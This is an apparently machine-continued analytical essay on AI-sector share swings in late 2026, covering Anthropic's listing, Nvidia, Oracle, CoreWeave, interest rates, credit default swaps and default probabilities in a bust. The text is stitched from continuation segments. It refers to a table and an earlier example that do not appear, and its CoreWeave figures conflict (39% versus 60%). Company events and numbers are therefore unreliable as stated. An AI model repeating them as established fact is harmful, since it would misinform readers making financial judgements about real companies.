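Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, then fell more than 8% the next day and closed near their offering price, NPR reports. A week later they rose 11% in a day. We can learn little from such large swings about whether Anthropic can pay its bills, especially as it had just raised so much cash.

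Smaller companies fared worse. Elice Group, a South Korean neocloud, priced its share sale on 6 October, when investors wanted almost 400 times as many shares as it was offering. Two weeks later, the shares fell more than 32% on their first day of trading.

### Interest rates, elections and Nvidia's chief executive

Higher interest rates can push down share prices even if nobody changes their mind about AI. At an interest rate of 4%, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today. At 5% it is worth about $61, or 9% less, while a profit due next year loses only 1% of its value. Companies that expect most of their profit in the distant future therefore suffer most, as do those that need to borrow. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September for the first time in more than three years.

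Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that rising rates would first call into question the "more speculative tails" of the building boom, by which he meant companies such as CoreWeave. His view fits the October falls well.

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, and many of them had promised tougher rules on AI and slower building of data centres. This would be bad for Nvidia, which sells chips for new data centres, but might help companies that already own working ones, because they would face less competition. The election also does not fully explain the timing, since it was on 3 November and the worst week began on the 16th.

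Huang resigned in November amid a personal scandal, and Nvidia's shares rose sharply when the board reinstated him on the 23rd, so part of the 23% fall reflected concern about who would run the company. If Nvidia made up an eighth of the Nasdaq's value, its fall would account for about 3 of the 10 percentage points that the index lost that week, and the other 7 would have other causes.

Croucher suggests that shares fell in November because investors were worried about how companies were paying for AI. If so, the shares of heavily indebted companies should have fallen most, yet Nvidia, which had little debt, fell more than twice as much as the index. Huang's departure may explain that. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who recommends AI shares, blamed a "panic driven sell-off" with several causes. The broad fall in the Dow fits his explanation at least as well as Croucher's.

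The causes are easier to separate on 4 December. The American government's ten-year borrowing cost fell that day, from 5.08% to 5.02%, so rising rates can't explain the losses. The news that day was that OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink* also attributes the losses to OpenAI's figures, which revived doubts about demand. CoreWeave and Oracle, which rely on OpenAI as a customer, fell much further than the market. Xinhua lists them among the big fallers, along with the chip designers AMD and Broadcom, but doesn't list any of the four hyperscalers.

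Nvidia is again a special case. Its shares fell after Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report, a day after senators questioned Huang about chips that may have been diverted.

### False alarms and late ones

AI shares have recovered from many scares, including the one in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Ma reports that Greenhaus pointed out in October that shares had gone on to new highs after every such warning in the past three years. Shareholders who sold at each warning would have missed large gains.

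Recoveries can also mislead. AI shares rose again on 1 December, and Amazon gained about 1.5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Luke Lango: "When bad headlines stop producing new lows, sellers are running out of ammunition." Three days later, Oracle's shares were at their lowest in more than three years and the market had lost all of the week's gain, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

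The recovery had never extended to Oracle's debt. The price of its five-year credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, reached a record 356 basis points on 25 November, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), and was about 364 the day before the December fall. These prices are better evidence of trouble at Oracle than a one-day fall in its shares, although they cover only a few weeks.

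Debt markets can also be slow to reflect danger. WorldCom had investment-grade ratings until May 2002 and was bankrupt by July. A low swap price would not rule out a large loss hidden in a hyperscaler's off-balance-sheet commitments. A steep fall in a company's share price doesn't mean it will fail, as Amazon showed after 2000.

### The chance of failing in a bust

Swap prices measure a firm's chance of default over the next five years, whether or not the AI boom ends badly. The survival argument depends on the chance of default if the boom does end badly, which is higher.

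Suppose there is a 40% chance of a bust within five years, and Amazon could default only in a bust. If its overall chance of default is 1%, its chance of default in a bust is 2.5%. If we take the 8% from the swap price at face value, its chance in a bust is 20%, which is too high to call Amazon "in no danger of going kaput". Amazon's risk in a bust therefore depends heavily on how far the swap price overstates the chance of default, and we can't tell that from a few weeks of trading.

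The table puts CoreWeave's chance of default at 60%. If the chance of a bust is again 40%, then even if CoreWeave were certain to default in one, that would explain only 40 of those 60 percentage points. The other 20 would have to come from the 60% of cases with no bust, so CoreWeave would have a one in three chance of defaulting even if the boom continued. If its true overall chance of default is 39%, as in the earlier example, a bust could explain all of it.

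Prices can also make failure more likely. A 12% fall in CoreWeave's share price means 12% less cash from the new shares it plans to sell. At an interest rate of 8.47%, refinancing all of the $108 billion that Oracle owed in November 2025 would cost about $9 billion a year in interest, two fifths of the cash its operations were bringing in. Oracle doesn't have to refinance it all at once, so the damage would build up over years. Amazon could easily afford to pay several percentage points more on new bonds, or it could stop selling them and build less.
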